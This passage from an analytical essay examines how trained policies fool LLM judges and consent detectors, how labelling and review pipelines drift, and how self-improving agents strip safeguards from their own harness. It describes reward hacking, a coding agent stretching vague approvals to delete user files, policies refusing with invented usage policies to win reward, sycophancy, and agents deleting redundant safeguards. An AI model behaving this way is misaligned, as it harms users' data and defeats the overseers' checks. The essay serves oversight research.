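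The accepted errors can be ordinary. In one solution, the policy correctly worked out that three people had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, then added these to get 31 instead of 41. The 7-billion-parameter judge scored the solution 0.82 out of 1.

Wang calls an accepted wrong answer a false positive. For the consent detector it corresponds to a missed violation, so *false acceptance* is a less confusing name. If a judge accepts a share $A_0$ of wrong answers before training and $A$ later, Wang's measure of how deeply the policy has fooled it is

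$$h = \frac{A - A_0}{1 - A_0}$$

With the 7-billion-parameter judge and the smaller policy, false acceptance rose from 16% to 47%, which gives an $h$ of about 0.37.

Wang's two planned comparisons went against the common view that judge hacking gets worse as the policy catches up with the judge. In one, the pair in which the judge had the larger lead over its policy reached an $h$ of 0.5 about 3.5 times sooner. The judge's own quality was a better predictor of how deeply it was fooled. Judges that had separated right from wrong answers better before training ended up less deeply fooled, with a rank correlation of −0.69 (95% interval −0.94 to −0.14), but 12 pairs are too few to separate the two explanations formally. Size alone is not a reliable predictor either, since judges of 7 to 8 billion parameters from three model families ended anywhere between 0.37 and 0.85.

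Wang's experiments involved no human reviewers. A person who redoes the sum will catch the mistake, but one who reads only for plausibility could accept it as readily as the judge did. Rewarding a policy for that person's approval would favour fluent errors over clumsy ones. The counselling model that Baldo and colleagues trained is closer to the human case because its reward model learned from psychologists' preferences. The fall in the counselling model's benchmark scores shows that the reward model made errors, but the psychologists themselves might have rejected the later replies.

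### Which exploit the policy finds first

A judge may have many weaknesses that a policy never uses. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, propose a way to predict the first one it will exploit. Training can only reinforce an exploit that the policy produces and the judge accepts, so they multiply the two rates. If the policy writes $N$ responses per training step, uses a pattern with probability $p$, and the judge accepts that pattern with probability $A$, then

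$$\text{exposure} = N \times p \times A$$

Suppose the coding agent makes 1,000 deletions per step. It relies on a vague approval in 4% of them, and the judge accepts half of these, which gives an exposure of 20. In another 0.5%, the agent cites an approval the user gave for a different folder, and the judge accepts 90% of these, which gives an exposure of 4.5. The agent will probably learn to exploit vague approvals first, even though the judge is much worse at catching approvals meant for a different folder.

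The researchers tested this on maths problems with judges that did see a reference answer. They looked at 14 patterns, such as answering with only an opening brace or the words "Thought process:". Exploitation occurred in 12 of the 36 main runs. The first exploited pattern had the highest exposure in all 12, but the highest false-acceptance rate in only six and the highest starting frequency in only two. In six further runs, where the two rates were highest for different patterns, the first exploited pattern again had the highest exposure in all six.

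These tests show which of several available exploits becomes dominant, but not whether a policy would find one unaided. The original policy produced any of the patterns in only 19 of 174,760 responses, so the researchers had to plant them through fine-tuning. Exposure predicts only which exploit dominates first, and in several runs a pattern that the judge accepted more often later overtook it.

Average accuracy was a poor guide to a judge's safety. Of two related judges, the one with 97.9% accuracy in ordinary tests was exploited in all three runs on hard problems. The other, with 93.3% accuracy, was exploited in only one of three. The more accurate judge accepted a lone opening brace on 63% of problems, compared with 13% for the other.

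Every case of exploitation occurred on hard problems. The training method compares each response with others to the same prompt. When honest attempts mostly fail, an accepted exploit is often the only rewarded response in its group, so training reinforces it much more strongly. The coding agent would face a similar situation on a task where it can rarely get clear consent, since stretching an old approval would be the easiest way to earn reward.

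### Reasoning judges and calibrated judges

Better judges should help, and two studies from 2026 suggest how much. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) compared judges that write out their reasoning before scoring with judges that score immediately. A stronger model, gpt-oss-120b, labelled the training data for both kinds of judge and served as the gold standard for testing the policies trained with them. After training, the two kinds of judge agreed about equally well with the gold standard on a fixed test set.

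Policies trained with the immediate judges earned rising scores from their own judge but falling scores from the gold standard. With reasoning judges, both scores rose. When the researchers read the outputs, they found that these policies had learned to refuse the request by citing a usage policy they had invented, then add an assessment that the refusal was appropriate. The trick worked even though the scoring instructions already contained a rule against adversarial outputs. It also worked on GPT-4.1, the default judge of a public benchmark, where a policy with 8 billion parameters beat Gemini 2.0 Flash in about 90% of creative-writing comparisons.

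A team that checked its detector's judge against a stronger judge would therefore have seen good agreement and missed the exploit. Hiding the policy's commentary on its own work might have removed much of this trick, and Anthropic's permission classifier already works without the agent's explanations. But this would not remove the user's remark about cleaning up.

The most encouraging result comes from Agnihotri and Kapoor (2026), in *Calibrated Decision Rewards*, who used a judge built by their own company, FuturixAI. A judge is *calibrated* if its stated probabilities match how often it is right, so that about 80% of the answers it scores at 0.8 are correct. They averaged the judge's verdicts over both orders of the answer options, then adjusted its probability $p$ with two fitted numbers, $a$ and $b$:

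$$r = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(a \ln\frac{p}{1-p} + b)}}$$

They fitted $a$ and $b$ on 1,024 labelled answers from other models and kept them fixed during training. Training raised a 1.7-billion-parameter policy's score on a standard maths test from 72.2% to 76.8%, compared with 76.9% when the reward came from the answer key. Random rewards produced no significant gain.

The judge also stayed fairly accurate as the policy changed. On 25,600 of the policy's own answers, the judge's probabilities differed from the actual share of correct answers by an average of 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same underlying language model used as an ordinary judge. The researchers saw no sign of reward hacking over 100 training steps.

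Calibration at the start probably doesn't explain this on its own, because Wang fitted the same kind of two-number adjustment before training and the policies still fooled the judges. FuturixAI's judge was much larger, at about 26 billion parameters, and was trained specifically to make decisions. FuturixAI also gave its policy a small penalty for moving away from its starting point, while Wang used no such penalty. The number of training steps may matter too, although the policies usually showed clear signs of hacking even Wang's best judge before step 60.

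The calibrated judge was less reliable on problems that the policy mostly failed. It gave answers to these problems an average probability of 0.28 of being correct, but only 17% were. This remaining overconfidence is a problem because Lyu, Zhao and Qin found exploitation only on hard problems.

### When the verdicts become training labels

All the judges in these experiments stayed frozen while the policy trained. None of the studies retrained a detector on a fooled judge's verdicts, but simple arithmetic shows what could happen.

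Suppose a judge labels 1,000 deletions that rest on vague approvals, and the user had consented to only 200 of them. The judge correctly accepts 190 of those 200. Before the agent trained against it, the judge wrongly accepted 20% of the other 800, and afterwards it wrongly accepts 60%. Assume that the detector cannot tell these deletions apart, so it gives them all a score equal to the share that the judge labels as unconsented:

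| | Before the agent's training | After the agent's training |
|---|---|---|
| Unconsented deletions labelled as consented | 160 | 480 |
| All deletions labelled as consented | 350 | 670 |
| Score the refitted detector learns | 0.65 | 0.33 |
| Verdict at a threshold of 0.5 | Block all | Allow all |

The verdict changes once more than 500 of the labels are "consented", which happens when

$$190 + 800A > 500$$

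or when false acceptance exceeds about 39%. Wang's 7-billion-parameter judge, the hardest of the eight to fool, ended at 47% with one policy and 54% with the other.

Testing on the new labels would hide the damage, as in the laundering example. Errors appear to fall from 670 to 330 when measured against the new labels, but they rise from 200 to 800 when measured against what users agreed to.

Adding more judges helps only if they make different mistakes, and the trick that Liu and colleagues found worked on several judges. Human reviewers who read only the transcripts might accept the same overly broad readings of approvals. The judge's overall accuracy would barely change. If the 1,000 vague approvals were part of a set of 20,000 deletions, the 320 additional wrong labels would lower it by 1.6 percentage points.

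## What happens when the borderline cases sent for labelling come from the policy?

Asking users what they agreed to is slow, so a team can label only a small share of the agent's deletions. *Active learning* lets the current model choose which cases people label next. Its most common form, *uncertainty sampling*, picks the cases the model is least sure about. If the detector gives case $x$ a probability $p(x)$ of being a violation and blocks at 0.5, the next case to label from the unlabelled pool $U$ is

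$$x^* = \arg\min_{x \in U}\, |2p(x) - 1|$$

The quantity is 0 on the boundary and 1 where the detector is certain.

MIT CSAIL's *Growing or Compressing Datasets* shows why this can save labels. Suppose the cases lie on a line and an unknown cut-off separates the two classes. Labelling a case next to the estimated cut-off rules out about half of the remaining positions where the true cut-off could be, as in a binary search. In the paper's example, about six such labels locate the cut-off as well as nearly 100 random ones. The error after $n$ labels shrinks like $2^{-n}$, compared with $1/n$ for random sampling.

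Gains on real data are smaller. In *TRACE* (2026), a classifier that attributes failures in recorded runs to their causes needed 300 labels with uncertainty sampling and 400 with random sampling to reach the same quality. *Hard Cases, Bad Labels* (Uy, 2026) compared the two methods on medical, banknote and telescope data. With correct labels, uncertainty sampling raised balanced accuracy by 1.1 to 1.8 percentage points, averaged over labelling budgets. In all these tests the pool was fixed, so retraining the classifier didn't change the cases in it.

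### Blind spots in a fixed pool

Uncertainty sampling can go wrong even then, because it never checks the cases the model classifies with high confidence. Langford, in *Active Learning*, gives an example with four groups along a line, holding 45%, 5%, 5% and 45% of the cases. The first few random labels nearly all come from the large outer groups, so the first boundary falls in the middle and later queries stay there. Even with unlimited labels, the method settles on a classifier with 5% error, although the best one has 2.5%. In an audit of a CV-sorting system, *Prioritize, Don't Decide* (2026) simulated six labelling budgets of 12 to 120 CVs, and uncertainty sampling selected one top-tier CV for labelling across all six.

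Average accuracy can improve even when a classifier catches fewer true signals at a given false-positive rate. On Uy's telescope data, uncertainty sampling improved balanced accuracy by 1.1 points but lowered the share of true signals caught by 3.2 points at a false-positive rate of 1% and by 9.2 points at 10%. These losses matter more than the gain in balanced accuracy for a permission detector, which has to keep false alarms rare.

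Labels near the boundary are also more likely to be wrong. *Active Learning with Imperfect Labels* (2025) models labelling errors this way, and *Margin-based sampling in high dimensions* (2022) warns that boundary sampling can waste its labelling budget on labels that are probably incorrect. Uy tested this by flipping labels more often near a reference boundary. On the breast-cancer data, at error rates from 2.5% to 20%, these errors reduced uncertainty sampling's advantage over random sampling by about one point more than randomly placed errors did. The other two datasets showed no such effect, and on average uncertainty sampling stayed ahead even with 30% of labels wrong.

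That is fairly reassuring about hard cases in general, but Uy's errors were equally likely in both directions and affected fewer than half of the labels at any point, so the majority verdict stayed correct everywhere. Reviewers who lean towards acceptance on hard cases, for the reasons in the previous section, can change the majority verdict.

### Why a policy might crowd the boundary

A policy trained against the detector also changes which cases exist. Ball and Haupt (2026), in *Don't Walk the Line*, argue that training a language model to avoid a safety filter often pushes its outputs close to the filter's boundary, where the filter makes most of its mistakes. Their remedy, *Boundary Guidance*, rewards distance from the boundary:

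$$R(x,y) = u(x,y) + |t(x,y) - 0.5|$$

Here $t$ is the filter's probability that answer $y$ to prompt $x$ is unsafe, and $u$ is a reward model's score for usefulness. The justification is a short theorem. If blocking an answer becomes more worthwhile and showing it becomes less worthwhile as $t$ rises, then a filter with the best possible threshold is least useful at that threshold.

Ball and Haupt trained four models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters on 7,880 prompts, about half of them jailbreaks. They had GPT-4.1 score the answers users would see after filtering. Harmfulness, on a scale from 0 to 3, fell for every model, for example from 0.19 to 0.04 for the 7-billion-parameter one. Helpfulness, on a scale from 1 to 4, rose by 0.03 to 0.13 for the three smaller models and fell by a statistically insignificant 0.05 for the largest. The helpfulness result is fragile, because in a variant trained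 without $u$, a different judge rated the three smaller models as less helpful than before training.

These results don't show how often crowding happens. Ball and Haupt compared their models only with the untrained originals, not with models trained in the usual way to avoid the filter, and did not measure how many outputs lay near the boundary. Crowding probably depends on the reward. If the coding agent is penalized only when the detector blocks a deletion, it gains nothing by being safer than the threshold requires, and stretching an approval as far as the detector allows may finish the task sooner. If the penalty grows with the detector's score, the agent has a reason to keep lowering that score below the threshold, until the detector is confident that the user consented. A team should check where the detector's scores for the agent's actions cluster before deciding which cases to label.

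Boundary Guidance would remove the borderline cases without necessarily removing the exploits. An exploit with a $t$ of 0.05 earns a bonus of 0.45, the same as an honest answer with that score. Ball and Haupt acknowledge that a model might learn to produce more of the outputs on which the filter is confidently wrong. Uncertainty sampling would then not select those outputs for labelling.

### A threshold that follows the cluster

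This example, with invented numbers, shows what can happen when the agent does crowd the boundary. Each deletion has a score from 0 to 100 for how far the user's approval falls short of covering it, and a score above 50 means the user has not consented. The detector allows deletions that score up to a threshold $\theta$, which starts at the correct value of 50.

Developers optimize the agent, and many of its deletions now cluster around the threshold, 70% of them in the five points just inside and 30% in the five points just outside. The cluster's average is therefore $\theta - 1$. Each round, reviewers label the 100 cases nearest the threshold, all from this cluster. They apply a cut-off $c$ of their own, which depends partly on the written rule and partly on the average $m$ of the batch in front of them, and they give hard cases three points' benefit of the doubt:

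$$c = 0.25 \times 50 + 0.75\,m + 3$$

Refitting moves the detector's threshold to the reviewers' cut-off. Substituting $m = \theta - 1$ gives

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 14.75 + 0.75\,\theta$$

Developers then optimize the agent against the new threshold, and the cluster moves with it.

For comparison, suppose reviewers label 100 deletions drawn at random. The cluster makes up 20% of all deletions and the rest are spread evenly from 0 to 100, so $m = 0.8 \times 50 + 0.2(\theta - 1)$ and

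$$\theta_{\text{new}} = 45.35 + 0.15\,\theta$$

| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, uncertainty sampling | 50.0 | 52.3 | 53.9 | 55.2 | 56.2 | 56.9 | 57.4 | 59.0 |
| Threshold, random sampling | 50.0 | 52.9 | 53.3 | 53.3 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.4 | 53.4 |

If deleting the raw measurements scores 55, uncertainty sampling leads the detector to allow it from the third round onward, while random sampling never does. Uncertainty sampling locates the reviewers' cut-off very accurately, but the cut-off keeps moving. Random sampling is slightly worse in the first round and less precise, with about ten labels in the five points above the threshold instead of thirty.

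The larger drift occurs only if reviewers compare cases with one another and the policy follows the threshold. If reviewers ignored the rest of the batch, both methods would settle at 53, because choosing cases by score does not by itself change the verdict on any of them. Uncertainty sampling would get there with fewer labels. If nobody retrained the agent, the cluster would stay where it was and the threshold would stop at 52.25. The weight of 0.75 on the batch is deliberately high. The experiments on changing standards support the direction of the effect, but not its size in this setting.

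### The same weakness under deliberate attack

Security researchers raised this concern long before anyone trained language models against filters. *Adversarial Learning* (Miller, Hu and colleagues, 2017) credits the original attack to *Adversarial Active Learning* (Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2014). The attacker plants cases near the learner's current decision boundary because the learner will choose them for labelling. *Adversarial Learning* notes that this attack appeared to rely on labelling mistakes, and asks whether it would work without them.

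Miller and colleagues drew two overlapping clouds of points and trained a linear classifier on five labelled points from each. In every round, the attacker projected all the available points onto the current boundary and planted the one whose label would help the classifier least. Strict uncertainty sampling chose the planted point each time. The labeller always answered according to the best possible boundary, yet after nine queries the learned boundary had visibly tilted away from it. Averaged over ten trials, the attack reduced accuracy for the first 15 queries, then the classifier recovered. The researchers suggest that labelling mistakes would probably make the damage last.

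Their remedy was to make selection unpredictable. With probability $p$, the learner chose the case expected to improve the classifier most, and otherwise it chose the case nearest the boundary. Accuracy under attack improved as $p$ rose from 0.25 to 0.75, while $p$ made little difference without an attack. In a second test, on images of handwritten fives and sixes with 784 pixels each, the attack delayed learning much more than in the first. Strict uncertainty sampling was the best method in that test when there was no attack, but it became the worst under attack.

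Miller's attacker differs from a monitored policy in two ways. The attacker knew the classifier exactly and picked the least helpful point, whereas a policy trained to pass the detector just produces what passes. But the attacker planted only one point per round, and a policy can fill the whole labelling queue. Later security work also targets the selection step. For example, *Selection-Based Vulnerabilities* (2025) covers hidden backdoors planted through correctly labelled examples.

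### Changing what goes into the batch

The simplest remedy is to reserve part of every batch for random cases. *A Holistic Approach to Undesired Content Detection in the Real World* (Markov, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes how OpenAI did this for its moderation classifier, choosing some samples at random, some with high scores, and some with scores closest to 0.5. However, random samples contain few violations. Only 3.4% of purely random samples contained undesired content, compared with about 40% of those chosen by the combined method. Random samples are also likely to miss rare exploits. If one deletion in 1,000 uses a particular exploit, a random sample of 200 deletions has an 82% chance of containing no example of it.

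Random sampling may lose less when the cases come from the current policy. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studied language models of up to 7 billion parameters, trained on preferences between their own latest outputs. Choosing pairs by an uncertainty-based method gave no consistent gain over choosing them at random, and each round of selection and updating took about 20 times as long. The uncertainty-based method did prevent some collapses in general ability in one weaker model. This evidence is indirect, because the study trained policies instead of detectors and its method did not simply pick the cases nearest a boundary.

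A quota by source limits how much of the batch the monitored policy can supply. If the cluster in the example above may fill only half of each batch, and the other half comes from deletions spread evenly from 0 to 100, the threshold settles at 54.2 instead of 59. Markov and colleagues used a softer version, weighting groups of samples by the square root of their size, so a group 100 times larger got only about ten times the weight. Quotas leave fewer labels for the agent's current behaviour, which retraining most needs to cover. They also do little if the other sources contain the same exploit, and they depend on a reliable record of where each case came from.

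Weighting can correct for uneven selection afterwards. In the method Langford describes, each case has a known probability $p$ of being labelled, and a labelled case counts $1/p$ times in training. If the team labels every borderline deletion but only 2% of the others, each labelled case from the others counts 50 times. With enough data, the result matches what labelling everything would give, provided that $p$ is above zero for every case. Strict uncertainty sampling doesn't meet this condition because it gives some cases no chance of being labelled, and weighting can't make up for their absence. As with reweighting old labels, weighting can also amplify mistakes, in this example by up to 50 times.

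Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, use the same weights to decide how much to audit. An auditor reviews every decision whose confidence score falls below a threshold and spot-checks the rest with probability $\gamma$. Finding an error in a spot check raises the threshold sharply, and finding one below the threshold lowers it slightly. If $\alpha$ is the target share of errors that escape review and $n$ is the expected number of errors, the method guarantees

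$$|\text{share of errors that escape} - \alpha| \le \frac{1/\eta + 1/\gamma}{n}$$

where $\eta$ sets the size of the threshold's steps. This holds even if the AI system adapts to every past audit, which makes it unusually well suited to a policy that responds to its detector. But rare errors weaken the guarantee. With $\gamma$ and $\eta$ both at 0.02, the bound is $100/n$, or ten percentage points after 1,000 errors and no guarantee at all after 100. The proof also assumes that the auditor is always right. A stretched approval that the auditor accepts never counts as an error, so it never raises the threshold.

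Deletions that the detector confidently accepts also need labels, because they will include the exploits if the agent has learned to satisfy the detector completely. Most of these labels will only confirm that the user consented. If 300 randomly chosen confident acceptances are all fine, the team can conclude with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 1% are violations. If the agent makes 100,000 such deletions, nearly 1,000 could still be violations.

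An audit can easily leave out cases that nobody has flagged. To audit its labellers, OpenAI's moderation team drew ten samples per category that annotators had marked as undesired and ten that the classifier scored above 50%. This is a sensible way to find mistakes when violations are rare, but it misses anything that both the annotators and the classifier passed. A successful exploit would be among those cases, so a team that checks deletions by asking users what they agreed to should include some that nobody has questioned.

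## How does pressure to deploy change which labels get corrected?

People are much more likely to question the consent detector's verdict when it wrongly blocks a deletion than when it wrongly allows one. After a wrong block, the user sees the agent stop, knows what they asked for, and can complain at once. The product team, which may have a launch date to meet, also sees the interruptions in its usage figures. After a wrong approval, the session continues. The user may notice weeks later that the measurements are gone, or never look for them. If the folder was shared, the person who lost the files may not know that an agent was involved.

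### Correct labels and a worse detector

In an earlier example, reviewers' mistakes made the detector drift in the policy's favour because the review queue was full of blocked actions. The same drift can happen even when reviewers make no mistakes.

Suppose 2,000 deletions are based on a general remark about cleaning up, and users consented to only 800 of them. The old detector scores them all close to 0.5, and small differences in wording, unrelated to consent, put half of each group on either side of the threshold. It therefore blocks 400 consented and 600 unconsented deletions, and allows the same numbers. Developers use these verdicts as training labels unless a reviewer changes them. Users contest 400 of the blocks but none of the deletions that went through. Reviewers correctly overturn 350 of the contested blocks and uphold the other 50.

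| | Truth | Labels before review | Labels after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconsented | 1,200 | 1,000 | 650 |
| Consented | 800 | 1,000 | 1,350 |
| Share unconsented | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.325 |

All 350 label changes were correct, and they reduced the number of wrong labels from 1,000 to 650. But the refitted detector cannot tell these cases apart, so it gives them all a score of 0.325 and allows every one. This doubles the number of unconsented deletions that get through, from 600 to 1,200. Training only on the reviewed cases would lower the score further, to 0.125, because only 50 of those 400 were unconsented. Reviewers would have to check nearly 600 of the 1,000 allowed deletions to bring the score back above 0.5, and nobody had complained about any of those deletions.

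### Labels that depend on earlier decisions

Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues named a closely related difficulty in *The Selective Labels Problem* (2017). A court learns whether a defendant would return for trial only if the judge grants bail, so the recorded outcomes depend on the judges' decisions. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, describes meeting the problem while advising a microlending company. Repayment records showed who had been right when the AI system was stricter than the loan officers, but when it was more lenient there was no record, because the officers had refused the loan.

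The consent detector has the opposite gap, because most of its labels come from contested blocks. If a new version allows a deletion that the old one blocked, a reviewed label may well support the change, but there is usually no label to show that it was right to block a deletion the old one allowed. Changes that favour the agent are therefore easier to justify with evidence, even when the opposite changes are needed more.

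D'Amour also points out that the two errors can hurt different people. An unpaid loan hurts the lender, while a wrongful refusal hurts the applicant. Similarly, when a folder is shared, a needless interruption and a wrongful deletion can affect different people.

Repeated retraining can make the problem as bad as the model allows. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a model that has one adjustable number between 0 and $B$. The best value on the full data is 0. But any value above 0 reveals labels for only 10% of the cases, and the best value on those cases is $B$. Retraining once on the visible labels therefore moves the number to $B$, as far as possible from the right answer. Nobody in the example reacts to the model, so this can happen even when the policy doesn't adapt to its detector.

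The proposed remedy is to keep the unlabelled cases in the training data and limit what their labels could be. Suppose users had consented to 60% of the deletions in one blocked group, and the consent rate in a similar group that was never blocked can differ by at most 20 percentage points. The second group's rate is then between 40% and 80%, and developers can train against nearly the worst case in that range. In a lending simulation with 400 rounds of retraining, this method ended closer to the result with complete labels than the alternatives did. Simply reusing data from earlier rounds was hardly better than training on the latest accepted applicants.

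The method requires knowing how quickly the rate can change between similar cases. Visible labels alone cannot establish this when a fixed threshold decides which cases get labelled. Valdrighi and colleagues estimated it from a small set of applicants accepted at random. For a detector, random checks of allowed deletions could provide the same estimate.

### An update rule that penalizes false alarms

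Some systems turn user reports directly into changes. *Nautilus Compass* (Wang, 2026) describes a detector that compares each prompt sent to a coding agent with short example sentences. Some describe good practice and others known mistakes, such as putting a secret key into a file because the project is small. Compass averages the prompt's similarity to the three best matches of each type. It raises an alert if the average for mistakes exceeds the average for good practice by more than 0.032, or if any single mistake matches closely enough. An alert adds a warning to the agent's context but blocks nothing.

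Users can mark an alert as a true or a false positive. If a mistake sentence was involved in $t$ true and $f$ false positives, Compass multiplies its weight by

$$0.7^{f} \times 1.1^{t}$$

and keeps the result between 0.05 and 2. A sentence with a low weight counts for less in the average and may drop out of the top three. The number of confirmed alerts needed to offset one false alarm is

$$\frac{\ln(1/0.7)}{\ln 1.1} \approx 3.7$$

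A sentence therefore loses weight unless at least 79% of its marked alerts are correct. For example, with seven correct and three wrong, its weight falls by a third. In effect, the rule treats a false alarm as 3.7 times as bad as a missed mistake. That may suit a tool that only gives warnings, but it would be a poor choice for protecting raw measurements.

The rule becomes harsher when users report false alarms more often than they confirm correct alerts. Suppose a sentence triggers 100 alerts and 90 are correct. Annoyed by the false alarms, users report eight of the ten, but they confirm only ten of the 90 correct alerts. The sentence's weight drops to $0.7^8 \times 1.1^{10} \approx 0.15$ despite its 90% accuracy.

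Compass also turns prompts from false alarms into new examples of good practice, and prompts from confirmed alerts into new examples of mistakes. Users can only label alerts that were raised, so a missed mistake cannot become a new example of either kind.

Compass has an acceptance gate to prevent feedback from making the detector worse. The gate runs the old and new versions on 100 prompts, half good practice and half mistakes, and compares their AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen mistake gets a more suspicious score than a randomly chosen good prompt. It accepts an update if AUC rises by more than 0.005, rejects it if AUC falls by more than 0.01, and flags anything in between as marginal. There are 2,500 pairs of a mistake and a good prompt, so an accepted update must put at least 13 more of them in the right order.

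The gate is useful protection because complaints cannot change the test prompts, and an update that merely silences alerts should not pass. But gains on some pairs can offset losses on others, and AUC ignores the alert threshold. If an update improved a few pairs and moved every score 0.02 towards good practice, the gate would accept it, and fewer mistakes would trigger an alert. The test set is also not fully independent, since ten of the example sentences are reworded versions of test prompts that an earlier version got wrong. Wang had tried the feedback loop only on synthetic alerts, so nobody yet knows how it behaves with real users.

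### When user approval becomes part of the reward

Developers can also use user feedback directly in a policy's training. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. Among other changes, OpenAI had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings and changed how the model used memory and recent data. In an early assessment, it said it believed these changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. Because OpenAI made the changes at the same time, it is unclear how much the ratings contributed.

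A reward signal can lose influence in this way without any change to the signal itself. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.2 below an honest one, while user ratings score it 0.6 above. If the ratings have weight $w$ and the primary signal has weight $1-w$, training favours flattery when

$$0.6w > 0.2(1-w)$$

or when $w$ is above 0.25. These numbers are invented. OpenAI notes that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, which makes the ratings useful. But people who enjoy a flattering answer have little reason to give it a thumbs-down.

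The decision to release the update also gave more weight to users' approval than to expert testers' concerns. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and people in a small trial liked it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the pre-release tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update based on the users' reactions, completed the rollout on 25 April 2025, and began to withdraw it three days later. The company has since committed to blocking launches over behaviour problems even when the evidence is only qualitative.

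This case shows that user satisfaction can outweigh a safety signal at a company that had already discussed the risk. It is not a case of laundering, because nobody relabelled an exploit.

### What false alarms cost

Product teams are often right to push for fewer false alarms. According to Anthropic, 62% of Claude Code's users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told the program to stop asking about shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks skipped. Asking about every command is about as strict as a filter can be, and it seems to have led many people to work without one.

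Replacing those prompts with a classifier that lets most commands through was probably the right way to loosen oversight. Among sessions flagged by Anthropic's safety systems, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the classifier contained a seriously harmful action that the user had not explicitly requested. This comparison is weaker evidence than the experiment with planted commands, because users chose their own mode and a model graded the sessions, but both favour the classifier.

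The classifier also couldn't be too strict, because Claude Code returns to manual approval after 20 blocks in a session. At the first stage's false-positive rate of 8.5%, an agent doing nothing wrong would reach that limit after about 235 checked actions on average. At the full system's rate of 0.4%, it would take about 5,000. The first stage alone would miss fewer violations while it was running, but many long sessions would return to manual approval, where users accept prompts almost automatically.

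In a smaller example, Compass was raising alerts on automatic system notices that arrived through the same channel as users' messages, because their technical vocabulary resembled some of the mistake sentences. A filter that skips text with the markers of such notices removed an estimated 80% of false alerts in the developer's own sessions. This change was justified regardless of anyone's score, since the detector was only meant to judge what users wrote. However, a user's message that imitates the markers would also go unchecked.

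Even a justified change can be hard to check for harm, because there is much more evidence about false alarms than about missed violations. Anthropic's tests of its classifier included so few violations that a different result on one of them changes the miss rate by about two percentage points, while a different result on one ordinary action changes the false-positive rate by 0.01 points. A team can therefore show that a looser detector interrupts people less often well before it can show whether the detector also misses more violations.

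### Accepting edits for their task success

In *Masked Erosion*, Liu and Long (2026) tested what happens when a safeguard's drawbacks are much easier to see than its benefits. They studied agents that improve themselves by rewriting their own *harness* (the prompts, notes and tool rules around a fixed model). An acceptance gate runs the old and new versions on a batch of tasks and keeps the new one if it does better.

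The researchers used two simulated environments, each with four written safeguards. In AppWorld, the agent's notes may contain another user's password. One safeguard labels each note with its owner, and another requires the agent to check a password against its own records before using it. In OpsSim, the agent clears out stale entries for an operations team, and one safeguard requires it to ask the owner before deleting anything. The researchers measured the harm under all 16 combinations of safeguards, then ran 411 improvement loops under ten gate rules. In 393 of the loops, the proposal in each round was to delete one randomly chosen safeguard. In the other 18, a language model freely rewrote the harness to make it cheaper to run. Most loops lasted eight rounds, with 40 tasks per batch, about four of which contained a trap.

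With DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as the agent, either of the two AppWorld safeguards described above was enough to prevent nearly all misuse. Deletions that left sufficient protection in place, which the researchers call *masked*, led to new misuse on 1.6% of trap tasks, compared with 42% for deletions that did not. A gate that checked four trap tasks would detect the smaller increase only about 6% of the time, because $1 - 0.984^4 \approx 0.06$. Since the gate detects almost no harm from a masked deletion, its decision depends on task success alone, and the redundant safeguard is removed.

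The cost of losing it showed up when the researchers moved the final harnesses to a weaker model, Qwen3-30B. Each row below covers six AppWorld loops:

| What the gate required | Loops that lost protection | Misuse under the weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| More tasks solved | 5 of 6 | 48% |
| More tasks solved, no new harm on the batch's trap tasks | 1 of 6 | 40% |
| More tasks solved, little harm and none of it new in 120 extra runs | 0 of 6 | 21% |
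| More tasks solved, still protected after removing any one remaining safeguard | 0 of 6 | 4% |
| A statistically significant gain in tasks solved | 0 of 6 | 0.4% |

Checking for harm kept the agent safe under the original model but did not preserve the backup safeguards. DeepSeek could rely on either safeguard, while the weaker model depended mainly on the labels naming each note's owner. Harnesses that were still safe with DeepSeek caused little harm under two stronger models.

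The significance test in the last row worked because the AppWorld safeguards barely reduced task performance. A deletion could therefore pass mainly by luck, which the test (McNemar's, which counts only the tasks where the two versions differ) is designed to rule out. But in OpsSim with a limit of three steps per task, DeepSeek solved 30% of ordinary tasks with all four safeguards and 100% with none. The test correctly detected that the gains from deleting safeguards were real, so it allowed the deletions, and DeepSeek lost its protection in 7 of 12 loops.

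### Why bigger test batches can be worse

A larger batch usually makes a test more trustworthy, but it also makes smaller gains detectable. With the usual 5% significance level, the test can accept a deletion once the new version solves five tasks that the old one failed and fails none that the old one solved, because $0.5^5 \approx 0.03$. Suppose a safeguard makes the agent fail a fixed share of tasks, and deleting it never makes a task harder. The chance of accepting one proposed deletion is then the chance that the batch contains at least five of those tasks. The table sets this simplified calculation beside the number of loops that lost protection in the experiments:

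| Tasks in the batch | Safeguard costs 3% of tasks | Safeguard costs 15% of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | under 0.1% chance | 17% chance; 0 of 6 loops |
| 40 | 1% chance; 0 of 6 loops | 74% chance; 6 of 6 loops |
| 120 | 37% chance; 5 of 6 loops | over 99% chance |

The result for 120 tasks is less certain than the others because those batches repeated tasks from a pool of 60. Counting each task once would have reversed 4 of the 10 accepted deletions. The comparison between 20 and 40 tasks does not have this problem. Before running the loops, So and colleagues also predicted where protection would break down.

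When a language model rewrote the harness freely, it seldom deleted a safeguard and more often weakened the checks inside it. One rewrite told the agent to verify an account only if it was already unsure who owned the note. Seven of the ten accepted edits to safety text relaxed a check, but so did 22 of the 32 rejected edits, so there is little evidence that the gates favoured laxer rules. The laxity came mainly from the model proposing the edits, which had been asked to cut costs. The gates selected for task success, and accepted edits kept an average gain of 7.5 percentage points on new tasks.

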